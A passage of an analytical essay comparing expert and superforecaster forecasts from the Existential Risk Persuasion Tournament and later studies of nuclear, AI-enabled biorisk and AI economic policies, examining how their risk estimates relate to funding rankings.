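| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. On their medians, about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. (Dividing one median by another is rough, but the gap is too big for that to matter.)

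The teams' arguments help explain the difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, forecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra would be unlikely targets. Survivors might still starve in a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, but forecasters disagreed sharply about how bad that would be. Some also argued that an AI system would have little reason to spend effort hunting down people in remote places. Others replied that, without hunting anyone, it might use up resources humans need or make the environment uninhabitable.

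The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every risk. Their forecast was eight times as high for AI extinction and seven times as high for nuclear extinction. The ratio of AI to nuclear extinction risk was therefore nearly the same for both groups, at 5.5 for the experts and 5.1 for the superforecasters. The difference in overall worry mostly cancels out of this ratio, much as p cancels when it multiplies every policy on a list. The institute also found that individual participants who gave higher forecasts for AI tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

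For catastrophes, the experts put AI ahead by a factor of 1.5, while the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead by a factor of 1.9.

Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that both groups put pathogens behind AI and nuclear weapons on both measures. Biorisk experts were more worried about pathogens. In the closing survey, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens alone was 1%, higher than the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear weapons, but only seven biorisk experts answered.

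The time horizon also matters. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 was fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe (0.5% against 0.01%), and nuclear extinction ten times as likely as AI extinction. A superforecaster who wanted to protect people over the next eight years had no good reason to put AI first.

### Where the money went

The surveys contained three allocation questions:

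- How would you divide an extra $10,000 for "X-risk avoidance"?
- How would you divide the time of 100 new researchers, all generalists who could work well in many fields?
- How would you divide $50 billion for "catastrophic risk avoidance" in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on it?

Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that in the closing survey superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk on the $50 billion question and put AI second. In each survey, both groups gave AI a smaller percentage on the $50 billion question than on the other two.

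"Largest" here means the largest single item on a list, so the ranking may depend on how the list divides the risks, an effect called partition dependence. Separate boxes for engineered and natural pathogens would probably attract more money to pathogens in total but still leave each box small compared with AI. AI's first place is therefore more reliable as a comparison with nuclear weapons than as a comparison with everything else.

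The superforecasters thought AI had about a 1 in 260 chance of ending humanity by 2100, but they still wanted the next $10,000 and the next hundred researchers to go to AI risk before any other risk. They evidently didn't see a low forecast as a reason not to spend, though people often read low forecasts that way.

### Did AI look underfunded?

Hadshar suggests that forecasters saw AI as "underfunded on the margin". The first two questions are about marginal allocation, and the third is about absolute allocation. A superforecaster might think nuclear risk deserves a bigger total budget than AI but already has plenty of funding, so the next dollar should go to AI.

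*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects rough spending figures. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The United States spent $5.2 billion on reducing nuclear threats in 2008, or about $7.2 billion in 2023 dollars, which is at least 140 times as much. Under logarithmic returns, nuclear work would therefore need to be at least 140 times as effective as AI work at the same level of spending to deserve the next dollar. Superforecasters thought the nuclear risk by 2100 was at most twice the AI risk, so unless they considered AI work nearly useless, the next dollar should clearly go to AI.

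However, the questions differ in more than whether the money is marginal. The $10,000 was for "X-risk", which most people in this field would read as extinction or something equally final, while the $50 billion was for catastrophic risk. That difference is enough to reverse the superforecasters' order, because they put AI ahead of nuclear weapons on extinction but behind on catastrophe. It should also reduce the experts' AI share on the $50 billion question, since their ratio of AI to nuclear risk falls from 5.5 for extinction to 1.5 for catastrophe. Respondents could therefore have produced the same pattern without considering current funding at all.

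The sums are also very different. Fifty billion dollars is at least a thousand times what the world was spending on AI risk each year, and a respondent might doubt that the field could use half of it. But $10,000 is so small that returns hardly diminish, so a respondent who took the question literally would give all of it to her favourite option.

The question about researchers is the best evidence for Hadshar's explanation, because its wording favours neither extinction nor catastrophe and AI still came first. But respondents might allocate people differently from money. They could easily think that AI risk needs research while nuclear risk needs diplomats, so a hundred clever generalists would be more useful for AI risk.

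I would be surprised if underfunding played no part, given how lopsided the spending was, but we can't tell from these three questions how much it mattered. A better design would vary one thing at a time. Half the respondents could divide an extra $10,000 to prevent extinction, and the other half an extra $10,000 to prevent catastrophes. The $50 billion question could come in the same two versions.

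### What is a 1% cut in risk worth?

The forum post that collects the spending figures also uses the superforecasters' numbers to calculate the value of reducing each risk. This is a personal calculation, and its author says they haven't checked the workings, but the method is simple enough to follow.

For example, a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 works out to 39.3 million expected deaths, about 1.5 million of them American. Cutting the risk by 1% of its current level (not by one percentage point) would save 15,000 American lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, that is $105 billion. The calculation treats all the deaths as happening at the end of the period, so it discounts this amount by 3% a year for 78 years, which leaves about a tenth, or $10.5 billion.

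The same steps give $2 billion for extinction from nuclear weapons. For catastrophes by 2100, they give $5.9 billion for AI and $11 billion for nuclear weapons. These amounts have the same ratios as the forecasts because the population, the value of a life and the discount rate are the same for both dangers. The calculation therefore doesn't independently support anyone's ranking, but it allows catastrophe and extinction to be compared on one scale, by counting deaths.

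If extinction kills everyone and any lesser catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' median forecasts imply about 57 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and about 48 million from nuclear weapons. A superforecaster who cared about deaths and thought money was equally useful against both risks would have divided the $50 billion almost evenly between them, with slightly more for AI.

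AI and nuclear weapons were close enough that a change in who answered could have reversed their order. Only 78 superforecasters answered the closing survey's questions on AI. Their median tournament forecast for AI extinction had been 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for the whole group, so those who dropped out tended to be more worried. Using 0.225% and leaving everything else unchanged lowers AI's expected deaths to about 43 million, fewer than for nuclear weapons. This doesn't prove that the dropouts caused nuclear risk to overtake AI in the closing survey, since the other medians may have moved too. But it is at least as plausible as superforecasters changing their minds, since few people did so on any question.

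Whether AI was underfunded also depends on how much current spending reduces the risk. The post estimates that a 1% cut in catastrophic risk by 2050 is worth about $300 million a year to the United States for AI and $750 million a year for nuclear weapons. On those figures, the $7.2 billion a year of American nuclear spending pays for itself only if it keeps the risk roughly 10% lower than it would otherwise be. The world's $10–50 million of AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by between 0.03% and 0.17%. It doesn't seem absurd to hope that spending billions of dollars on securing weapons and materials would cut the risk of nuclear war by a tenth, so nuclear spending may have been good value, but AI spending had to achieve far less to be worthwhile. The post cautions that nobody knows how much existing spending reduces either risk.

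A donor would expect to save more lives per dollar than a government would. One commenter on the post noted that a charity such as the Against Malaria Foundation can save a life for around $5,000, over a thousand times less than $7 million. By that standard, a 1% cut in the world's total catastrophic risk is a bargain only if it costs less than $1 billion, rather than $1 trillion. This is another difference between the XPT's two questions, since $10,000 sounds like a donor's money and $50 billion like a government's.

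The method comes from Shulman and Thornley, who argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on these risks, without appealing to the interests of distant generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone. If American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, then avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that value could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified.

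The XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1%, close to Jones's example. The superforecasters put it at 0.03%, which makes avoiding it worth $3,000 per person instead of $100,000. The two groups could agree that AI should have the largest share of a fixed budget and still disagree widely about how large the budget should be. The XPT questions fixed the budget in advance, so the allocations could not reflect this disagreement.

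All of these sums also depend on very small probabilities, which people are bad at expressing. The institute surveyed the public alongside the tournament, and respondents' estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change estimates by a factor of a thousand, and nobody in the discussion had tested it on either group.

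### Risks are not policies

The respondents divided their money among risks, not among ways of reducing them. A respondent who gave half her budget to AI might have wanted to fund technical safety research and might have opposed every AI law then under discussion. Another might have wanted the whole sum spent on lobbying for a treaty. The question about researchers leans towards technical research, but a policymaker can't use any of the three questions to determine whether outside testing deserves more money than chip enforcement.

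The forecasts can't fill the gap either. Williams notes as a limitation of the XPT that participants gave all-things-considered forecasts, so each forecast includes a guess about which policies governments would adopt, and that guess can't be separated out. Some teams argued that regulation would keep AI risk down, and others that it wouldn't. One superforecaster may have put the risk at 0.38% because she thought the technology fairly harmless, while another may have given the same number because she thought it very dangerous but expected regulators to step in. The second has a strong reason to fund AI policy, and the first has hardly any.

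The answers are also dated, because forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The marginal answers are probably the most dated, since they depend on what everyone else is spending as well as on the danger. The closing survey gives some idea of how the superforecasters might have reacted to faster progress. When they assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

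Williams suggested that future studies ask for forecasts conditional on particular policies, as the 2024 study of nuclear weapons policy went on to do.

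## How did experts and superforecasters rank nuclear policies for funding?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2024 study with Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters to rank specific policies for funding and to make the forecasts that such a ranking should be based on. Readers can therefore check the rankings against the forecasts, which they can't do with the XPT's budget questions.

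They defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents before 2045 in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. That threshold is much lower than the XPT's, which was a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

### Two surveys and nine policies

The researchers began by interviewing 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy. In the spring of 2024, they ran a first survey, mostly about events that might raise or lower nuclear risk. They then used the interviews, the survey and proposals from organisations in the field to list policies that could affect the risk and that governments might realistically adopt. The second survey, that summer, was about policies, and 109 experts and 39 superforecasters completed both surveys.

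Respondents earned $250 for finishing the two surveys, plus $50 an hour for up to ten hours beyond the first five. The average payment was $525. The median superforecaster spent about 13 hours on the surveys and the median expert about 7.5. Respondents could also win prizes for well-argued reasons and for accuracy on some questions. The reciprocal scoring covered the overall risk of a catastrophe and various events before 2030, but not the policies' effects, so the main reward for thinking hard about those effects was the prize for well-argued reasons.

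Everyone considered the same six general policies:

- A crisis communications network, over which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could talk in pairs or as a group, even if an attack had damaged ordinary communications.
- Failsafe reviews, in which every nuclear-armed state looks for ways that a false alarm, a technical fault or a human mistake could lead to a launch, and plans how to prevent it.
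- Rules on AI in nuclear command systems. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to assess the risks of using AI models in these systems, and would suspend the uses they judged too dangerous.
- Ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by all nuclear-armed states.
- A treaty to stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, signed by the same five countries plus India and Pakistan.
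- An end to the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The vice president and the Speaker of the House would have to approve a launch, and could refuse if they thought the order invalid or contrary to the law of armed conflict.

Each respondent also picked a rivalry they knew about, such as India and Pakistan or China and the United States, and considered three policies specific to it. That made nine policies to rank.

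Respondents forecast each policy's causal effect on the risk and its chance of adoption with and without the $500 million campaign. They then ranked all nine policies twice, once for adoption and once for funding.

Respondents ranked the policies rather than dividing money among them, so their answers don't show how strongly they preferred their first choice to their second. The forecasts don't show how respondents would have split the money either, because they cover only the effects of a full grant, not of a smaller amount such as $250 million.

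### What the two groups expected

These are the median forecasts. The arrows show how the chance of adoption changes with the $500 million:

| Policy | Relative risk, experts | Relative risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 15% → 25% | 10% → 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 0.80 | 0.90 | 15% → 30% | 7% → 10% |
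| AI rules | 0.80 | 0.93 | 20% → 30% | 9% → 12% |
| Test-ban treaty | 0.90 | 0.95 | 6.5% → 10% | 5% → 7% |
| Ending sole authority | 0.90 | 0.97 | 10% → 20% | 4% → 5% |
| Weapons-material treaty | 0.91 | 0.97 | 5% → 6.5% | 5% → 9% |

The superforecasters expected less from every policy than the experts did. They also thought every policy was less likely to happen, except the treaty on weapons material, for which the two groups' medians were equal.

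Supporters of the crisis network often cited the Cuban Missile Crisis and argued that leaders who can reach each other quickly are less likely to misread each other. Sceptics replied that most of the rival governments already have hotlines, and that the problem is getting authoritarian leaders to answer them. The main disagreement about the reviews was how much accidents matter. Some respondents expected governments to find and fix dangerous faults, while others thought nearly all the danger comes from deliberate use, which a review of alarms and switches wouldn't prevent.

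The groups disagreed most about the AI rules, which experts thought would cut the risk by 20% and superforecasters by 7%. Many of the doubters said that no government intended to let AI make launch decisions anyway, or that nobody could verify compliance. A few said they didn't know enough about AI to judge.

Respondents also disagreed about what the money could achieve. Many thought the obstacles were political, and one pointed out that no country would let an outside body examine its nuclear weapons systems in detail. Others expected the grant to pay for the secure communications network's technology and installation, not just for campaigning. This expectation probably helped the network compete with treaties, which mostly need signatures rather than equipment.

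### Wanting a policy and wanting to fund it

The next table gives the average rank of each general policy out of nine, where 1 is the most favoured:

| Policy | Experts, to adopt | Experts, to fund | Superforecasters, to adopt | Superforecasters, to fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Failsafe reviews | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| AI rules | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
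| Test-ban treaty | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Weapons-material treaty | 5.2 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Ending sole authority | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Experts and superforecasters ranked all six policies in the same order for funding, although their median forecasts of a catastrophe differed (5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters). The network was a top-three choice for 70% of experts and 77% of superforecasters, and the reviews were for 61% and 62%, respectively.

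Among experts, the reviews and the AI rules nearly tied for second place, with average funding ranks of 3.48 and 3.61. Given how much the 109 experts disagreed, each average has a standard error of about 0.2, which is larger than the gap. The gap was wider among superforecasters, but there were only 39 of them.

The AI rules gained most when experts ranked policies for funding rather than adoption. The share of experts who put them in their top three rose from 39% to 52%, while the share for the test-ban treaty fell from 41% to 28%. The forecasts help explain this. The median expert gave the treaty a 6.5% chance and expected $500 million to raise it by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with ten points for the AI rules. Many experts evidently wanted the test ban but doubted that a campaign could achieve it. The shift is good evidence that respondents understood the difference between the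 two rankings.

Views on deterrence may also have affected the rankings. Superforecasters who thought deterrence inherently fragile gave the network an average rank of 1.7, compared with 3.5 among those who thought deterrence could be robust. Perhaps people who distrust deterrence put more weight on being able to talk in a crisis. But the experts showed no such difference, and the superforecasters' result compares roughly 10 people with 18. Williams and colleagues made eight comparisons of this kind, so one large gap is weak evidence.

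### Checking the ranks against the forecasts

By the earlier formula (risk × rise in the chance of adoption × share of the risk removed), the experts' medians make funding the crisis network worth 5% × 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.125 percentage points of risk. The same calculation for every policy, using each group's medians, gives:

| Policy | Experts (percentage points) | Superforecasters (percentage points) |
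|---|---|---|
| Failsafe reviews | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Crisis network | 0.125 | 0.012 |
| AI rules | 0.10 | 0.0021 |
| Ending sole authority | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Test-ban treaty | 0.018 | 0.0010 |
| Weapons-material treaty | 0.007 | 0.0012 |

The superforecasters' figures fit their funding ranks well. The network comes first by four to one, followed by the reviews and the AI rules, and ending sole authority comes last. The two treaties are in the opposite order, but their average ranks were almost equal.

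The experts' figures differ from their ranking in two ways. In the figures, the reviews come ahead of the network, which the experts ranked first, and ending sole authority comes fourth, although they ranked it last.

The first difference deserves little weight. The reviews rank above the network only because their median chance of adoption with funding is 30%, compared with 25% for the network. Forecasters like round numbers, so a few people choosing 25% instead of 30% can move a median by five points. If the reviews' median had been 25%, their value would have been 0.10 and the network would have ranked higher.

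Multiplying medians can also mislead, because the result can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose three experts are judging a grant. The first thinks it would raise the chance of adopting a policy by 20 percentage points, but that the policy wouldn't reduce the risk. The second thinks the policy would cut the risk by 20%, but that the grant wouldn't help it pass. The third expects a ten-point increase and a 10% cut. The medians are ten points and 10%, so their product makes the grant look worthwhile, even though two of the three experts think it would achieve nothing.

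This error was large in the survey. Multiplying the experts' median risk (5%) by their median effect for the test ban (a 10% reduction) gives a cut of 0.5 percentage points. When Williams and colleagues calculated the cut implied by each expert's own forecasts, the median was only 0.05 points. For the treaty on weapons material, the two figures are 0.45 and 0.01 points. About four in ten experts thought each treaty would have no effect. The middle expert therefore expects only a small benefit, and her implied cut is even smaller if she also thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

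Multiplying these individual cuts for all six policies by the same rises in adoption as before puts the network back in first place for the experts, at 0.085 points compared with 0.075 for the reviews.

The order changes again in a third version, which uses the median factor by which respondents thought the money would multiply each policy's chance of adoption. The researchers reported these factors separately. For the experts, the factor was 1.4 for the network and 1.5 for both the reviews and the AI rules. Applying these factors to the median chances without funding, and using the median relative risks again, puts the AI rules first on 0.10 points, with the network and the reviews tied on 0.075. The network's lead among superforecasters also shrinks, from four to one to about 1.6 to one. Their median forecast for the network rises from 10% to 18% with funding, but their median factor of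 1.3 would raise it only to 13%.

Based on the published medians, any of three policies could rank first for the experts, and we can't conclude that experts misjudged the network. The proper test would be to calculate the value of each grant from each respondent's own answers, compare it with that respondent's ranking, and only then average across people. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025), the needs for future work that Williams discussed included better ways of eliciting and aggregating forecasts.

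### Why did launch authority come last?

The second difference remains. In all three versions of the calculation, ending sole authority comes fourth for the experts and is at least two and a half times as valuable as the test ban. Yet the experts ranked it below the test ban for funding, with an average rank of 6.3 against 4.7.

Some respondents argued that the change would be dangerous because it would slow the United States down in a crisis and make its nuclear deterrent less credible. But only 8% of experts expected it to raise the risk of catastrophe, which is too few to explain the result. To move the average rank from 4.7 to 6.3 by themselves, they would each have had to rank the policy 20 places lower, which is impossible because the list had only nine policies.

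The experts ranked the policy low because they didn't much want it adopted, not because they doubted the campaign. The median expert expected the money to double the chance of adoption, from 10% to 20%, and the policy ranked slightly higher for funding than for adoption.

The median expert thought that ending sole authority and a test ban would each cut the risk of 10 million deaths by a tenth, and similar proportions expected some reduction (64% for ending sole authority and 61% for the test ban). But when asked which policies they would like to see in force, experts gave the test ban an average rank of 4.3 and ending sole authority 6.7. They probably ranked the two differently because they were weighing other effects too. A respondent might think that a slower American response would leave that risk unchanged or a little lower, but would also worry allies or encourage a smaller war. She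 might value a test ban for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as preventing contamination from test sites.

The survey asked about other good and bad effects of each policy, so the researchers clearly expected respondents to have them in mind. The instructions for the funding ranking didn't tell people to count only effects on catastrophic risk. On that reading, an expert who ranked launch authority last wasn't being inconsistent, because her ranking included effects that the formula leaves out.

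### A policy that was already likely

Ten experts who chose the rivalry between China and the United States considered a regular, high-level dialogue between the two governments about nuclear weapons. Their median forecasts were that the dialogue would cut the risk by 25%, and that $500 million would raise the chance of it happening from 45% to 55%. If they shared the other experts' 5% estimate of the risk, a grant for the dialogue would reduce that risk by an expected 0.125 percentage points, the same as a grant for the network.

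That figure is too low because measuring from the unconditional forecast undervalues policies that governments may well adopt anyway. Dividing the figure by the chance that governments don't adopt the policy corrects for this. The correction raises the network's figure from 0.125 to about 0.15 and changes none of the six general policies' figures by more than a quarter. It raises the dialogue's figure from 0.125 to 0.23, which is higher than the corrected figure for any general policy.

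The ten experts nevertheless ranked the dialogue lower for funding (4.0 on average) than for adoption (3.4). They may have thought it didn't need the money because it had nearly an even chance of happening without it. But for a funder, raising a policy's chances by ten percentage points is worth as much from 45% as from 15%. Ten people are far too few to show that the dialogue was the best choice, and Williams and colleagues advise caution about all the results for particular rivalries. Still, designers of similar surveys should watch for respondents marking down a policy because they expect it to happen anyway, even when a grant would raise its chances.

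### Weak points in the forecasts

Respondents found it hard to count only a policy's own effects. They were told to leave out what a policy's adoption would suggest about the world, but some wrote that if every nuclear power took part in failsafe reviews, it would be a sign of better cooperation. Others made the same argument about the AI rules.

Comparing the two surveys raises the same doubt. In the first, respondents could treat an arms control agreement between Russia and the United States or NATO as a sign of better relations, and the median expert gave a relative risk of 0.8, a 20% cut in risk. In the second, 25 experts judged a successor to New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, and were supposed to ignore what it would reveal about relations. Their median was also a 20% cut. If they had removed the effect of better relations, the cut should have been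 smaller. The match isn't conclusive, because the second survey described a stricter treaty and fewer people answered.

Respondents assumed the network would be running by 2030 when they judged its effect, but the deadline in their adoption forecasts was 2033. A network that starts in 2033 has 12 years to prevent a catastrophe before 2045, instead of 15, so the calculations above overstate its value by up to a quarter if the danger is spread evenly over time.

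A government can also adopt a policy without carrying it out seriously. One respondent suggested that a nonprofit could get its failsafe reviews by splitting $4 million among the countries other than the United States and giving them a template. That might count as adoption, but it is hard to believe that the resulting reports would cut the risk of nuclear war by a fifth. The formula multiplies the chance of adoption by the effect of a policy that governments intend to carry out, so it overvalues grants that mostly buy nominal compliance.

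For every general policy except ending sole authority, the researchers treated a forecast that the policy would raise the risk as an error unless the respondent had explained it. They deleted all the policy-effect forecasts of 12 experts and one superforecaster who had made at least three errors. Screening for errors was reasonable in a long survey where a misplaced decimal point could change an answer tenfold, but this rule was one-sided because it kept unexplained forecasts that a policy would lower the risk. The published figures show nobody expecting the AI rules to raise the risk, although the summary of written comments mentions several people who thought they might. The deletions can't have changed the medians much, but the published figures don't prove that everyone thought the policies harmless.

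### The limits of the study

The results imply a rough cost per life saved. By the experts' medians, spending $500 million on failsafe reviews reduces risk by 0.15 percentage points. With 10 million deaths at stake, that saves 15,000 lives in expectation, at about $33,000 each. By the superforecasters' medians, even the network saves only 1,200, at over $400,000 each.

Williams and colleagues warn against using their results this way. Ten million deaths is only the threshold for a catastrophe, and a large nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter could kill far more. Much of a policy's value may lie in preventing those wars, which the survey didn't ask about separately. Accounting for them could change the order of the policies as well as the price. For example, a treaty that limits the size of arsenals might do little to prevent a war but greatly reduce the number of deaths, so it would score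 badly on a question with a single threshold.

The researchers also acknowledge that their list leaned towards restraint. Some specialists think that stronger arsenals make war less likely, but none of the six general policies would strengthen an arsenal. The only policies that would do so gave low-yield weapons a bigger role, and only people who chose Russia and NATO could see them. A hawkish expert still had to rank nine policies, so her top three may have included one she disliked.

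Most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, and few had served in government. The survey was only in English, and none of the experts gave Russia or China as their country of residence. Five of the six general policies need the agreement of the Russian and Chinese governments. The value of every grant depends on the adoption forecasts, and these came almost entirely from people observing the two governments from outside.

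## Do experts and forecasters agree on which AI policies would work?

Williams and colleagues collected both forecasts and a funding ranking for nuclear policies. Researchers have asked experts and forecasters some of the same questions about AI, but not how they would spend a $100 million budget. The answers still show how similar the two groups' starting beliefs are, which matters because people who disagree about what a policy does will probably disagree about funding it too.

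### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

The closest parallel to the nuclear forecasts concerns biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. Respondents then considered thirteen ways large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might become more capable. The median expert expected the risk to rise to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

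For the policy questions, respondents imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%, and at 0.4% if two sets of safeguards were in place:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep the weights private and guard against jailbreaking. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and jailbreaking means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
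- Companies in major economies that sell synthetic DNA and similar materials would have to screen their customers and orders.

Dividing 0.4 by 1.25 gives a relative risk of 0.32, a cut of about two-thirds. The experts' median for the best nuclear policy was 0.75, a cut of only a quarter. One reason for the difference is that the 0.32 covers both sets of safeguards at once. It could come from two independent measures that each cut the risk by 43%, or from one that cuts it by 68% and another that does nothing. A funder choosing between a campaign for DNA screening and a campaign for private weights would need to know how much each measure cuts the risk.

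The two groups seem to have agreed. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results on the model capabilities as similar to the experts', and reports that both groups thought safeguards could reduce the risk substantially. In the nuclear study, by contrast, the superforecasters expected less from every policy than the experts did. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a smaller exercise, also suggests agreement. It uses a simple model to estimate how much AI might raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. In the model, that chance rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI lets many more science graduates make complex viruses and plan attacks. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians.

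Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Both groups were badly wrong about when models would match the virologists. Most respondents thought it wouldn't happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

### What happened when the condition came true

If the experts' conditional forecast was a good guide, o3's result should have raised estimates of the risk from 0.3% towards 1.5%, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Some months after the o3 result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The samples were different, and the question now also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, though that change should have raised the answers. Perhaps, once a model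 had passed the test, people decided that the test meant less than they had thought. The same could happen with policies. A forecast of the risk "if governments require screening" is a guess about what the forecaster would believe in that situation, and that guess may be wrong.

The purpose of the new survey was to predict a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from the summer of 2025. These are the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks, with the actual results:

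| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. So the people who knew most about the laboratory work were furthest off, and the generalists came closest. This is only one trial with small groups. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups kept the same order in a little over three-quarters of the samples, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

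After seeing the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change seems about right for a trial that found no significant benefit but didn't rule one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the trial in full, estimates that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also well behind the ones people use now.

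In the follow-up, respondents gave a median risk of 1.3% if half the novices in a future trial succeeded, close to the 1.25% from the first study. But they expected only 11% of novices with access to language models to succeed by 2030. The safeguards therefore look most valuable under conditions that these respondents did not expect by 2030. If the risk is 0.3%, cutting it by the same two-thirds would remove 0.2 percentage points a year instead of 0.85. Even 0.2 is probably too high, because protection against jailbreaking wouldn't prevent epidemics that don't involve AI. However, the 11% forecast may be too low, because the first study's respondents expected o3's level of performance to arrive years later than it did.

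### Support for six economic policies

The best direct comparison of the two groups' policy views comes from economics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI specialists, 27 came from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar organisations. About 3% of the invited experts finished the survey, compared with 70% of the superforecasters, so the AI specialists may not be typical of their field.

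Everyone considered six policies for the United States:

- Retraining support, worth up to $25,000 a year for people who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation.
- More generous unemployment insurance for the same people, paying 75% of their old salary for up to 18 months.
- A universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult.
- A "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend about $120 billion a year on speeding up AI progress.
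- A compute tax on the electricity that the largest AI operations use.
- A job guarantee, offering work at $15 an hour or more to any adult who wants it.

Only the compute tax and the Manhattan Project are AI governance interventions. The other four deal with the consequences of AI. These are the shares of each group who wanted the policy, with at most minor alterations:

| Policy | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Economists | Public |
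|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support | 69.2% | 76.3% | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance | 55.8% | 63.2% | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Compute tax | 42.3% | 44.7% | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Basic income | 34.6% | 39.5% | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 34.6% | 28.9% | 13.7% | 57.1% |
| Manhattan Project | 34.6% | 21.1% | 55.8% | 44.6% |

AI specialists and superforecasters ranked the top three policies in the same order. The next three tied among AI specialists, so the two rankings don't conflict. The groups differed most on the Manhattan Project, which 18 of the 52 AI specialists (35%) and 8 of the 38 superforecasters (21%) supported. Samples this small would show a gap at least that wide about one time in six even if AI specialists and superforecasters in general supported it equally.

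The economists differed from the other groups. A majority of them wanted the Manhattan Project, and hardly any wanted a job guarantee. Whether experts agree with superforecasters therefore depends on which experts a researcher recruits. For a policy like the compute tax, both economists and AI specialists could reasonably be called the domain experts.

Support is also a poor measure of priorities. The average respondent supported 2.7 of the six policies in each of the three specialist groups and 3.5 among the public. Unlike in most surveys, each policy came with a tax to pay for it. But respondents judged the policies one at a time, so someone could approve basic income, the Manhattan Project and the job guarantee without noticing that together they would require a value-added tax of 16.2%.

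### Effects, support and the chance of adoption

Karger and colleagues also asked how each policy would affect economic growth and the labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work. They told respondents to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt the policy, much as Williams and colleagues had.

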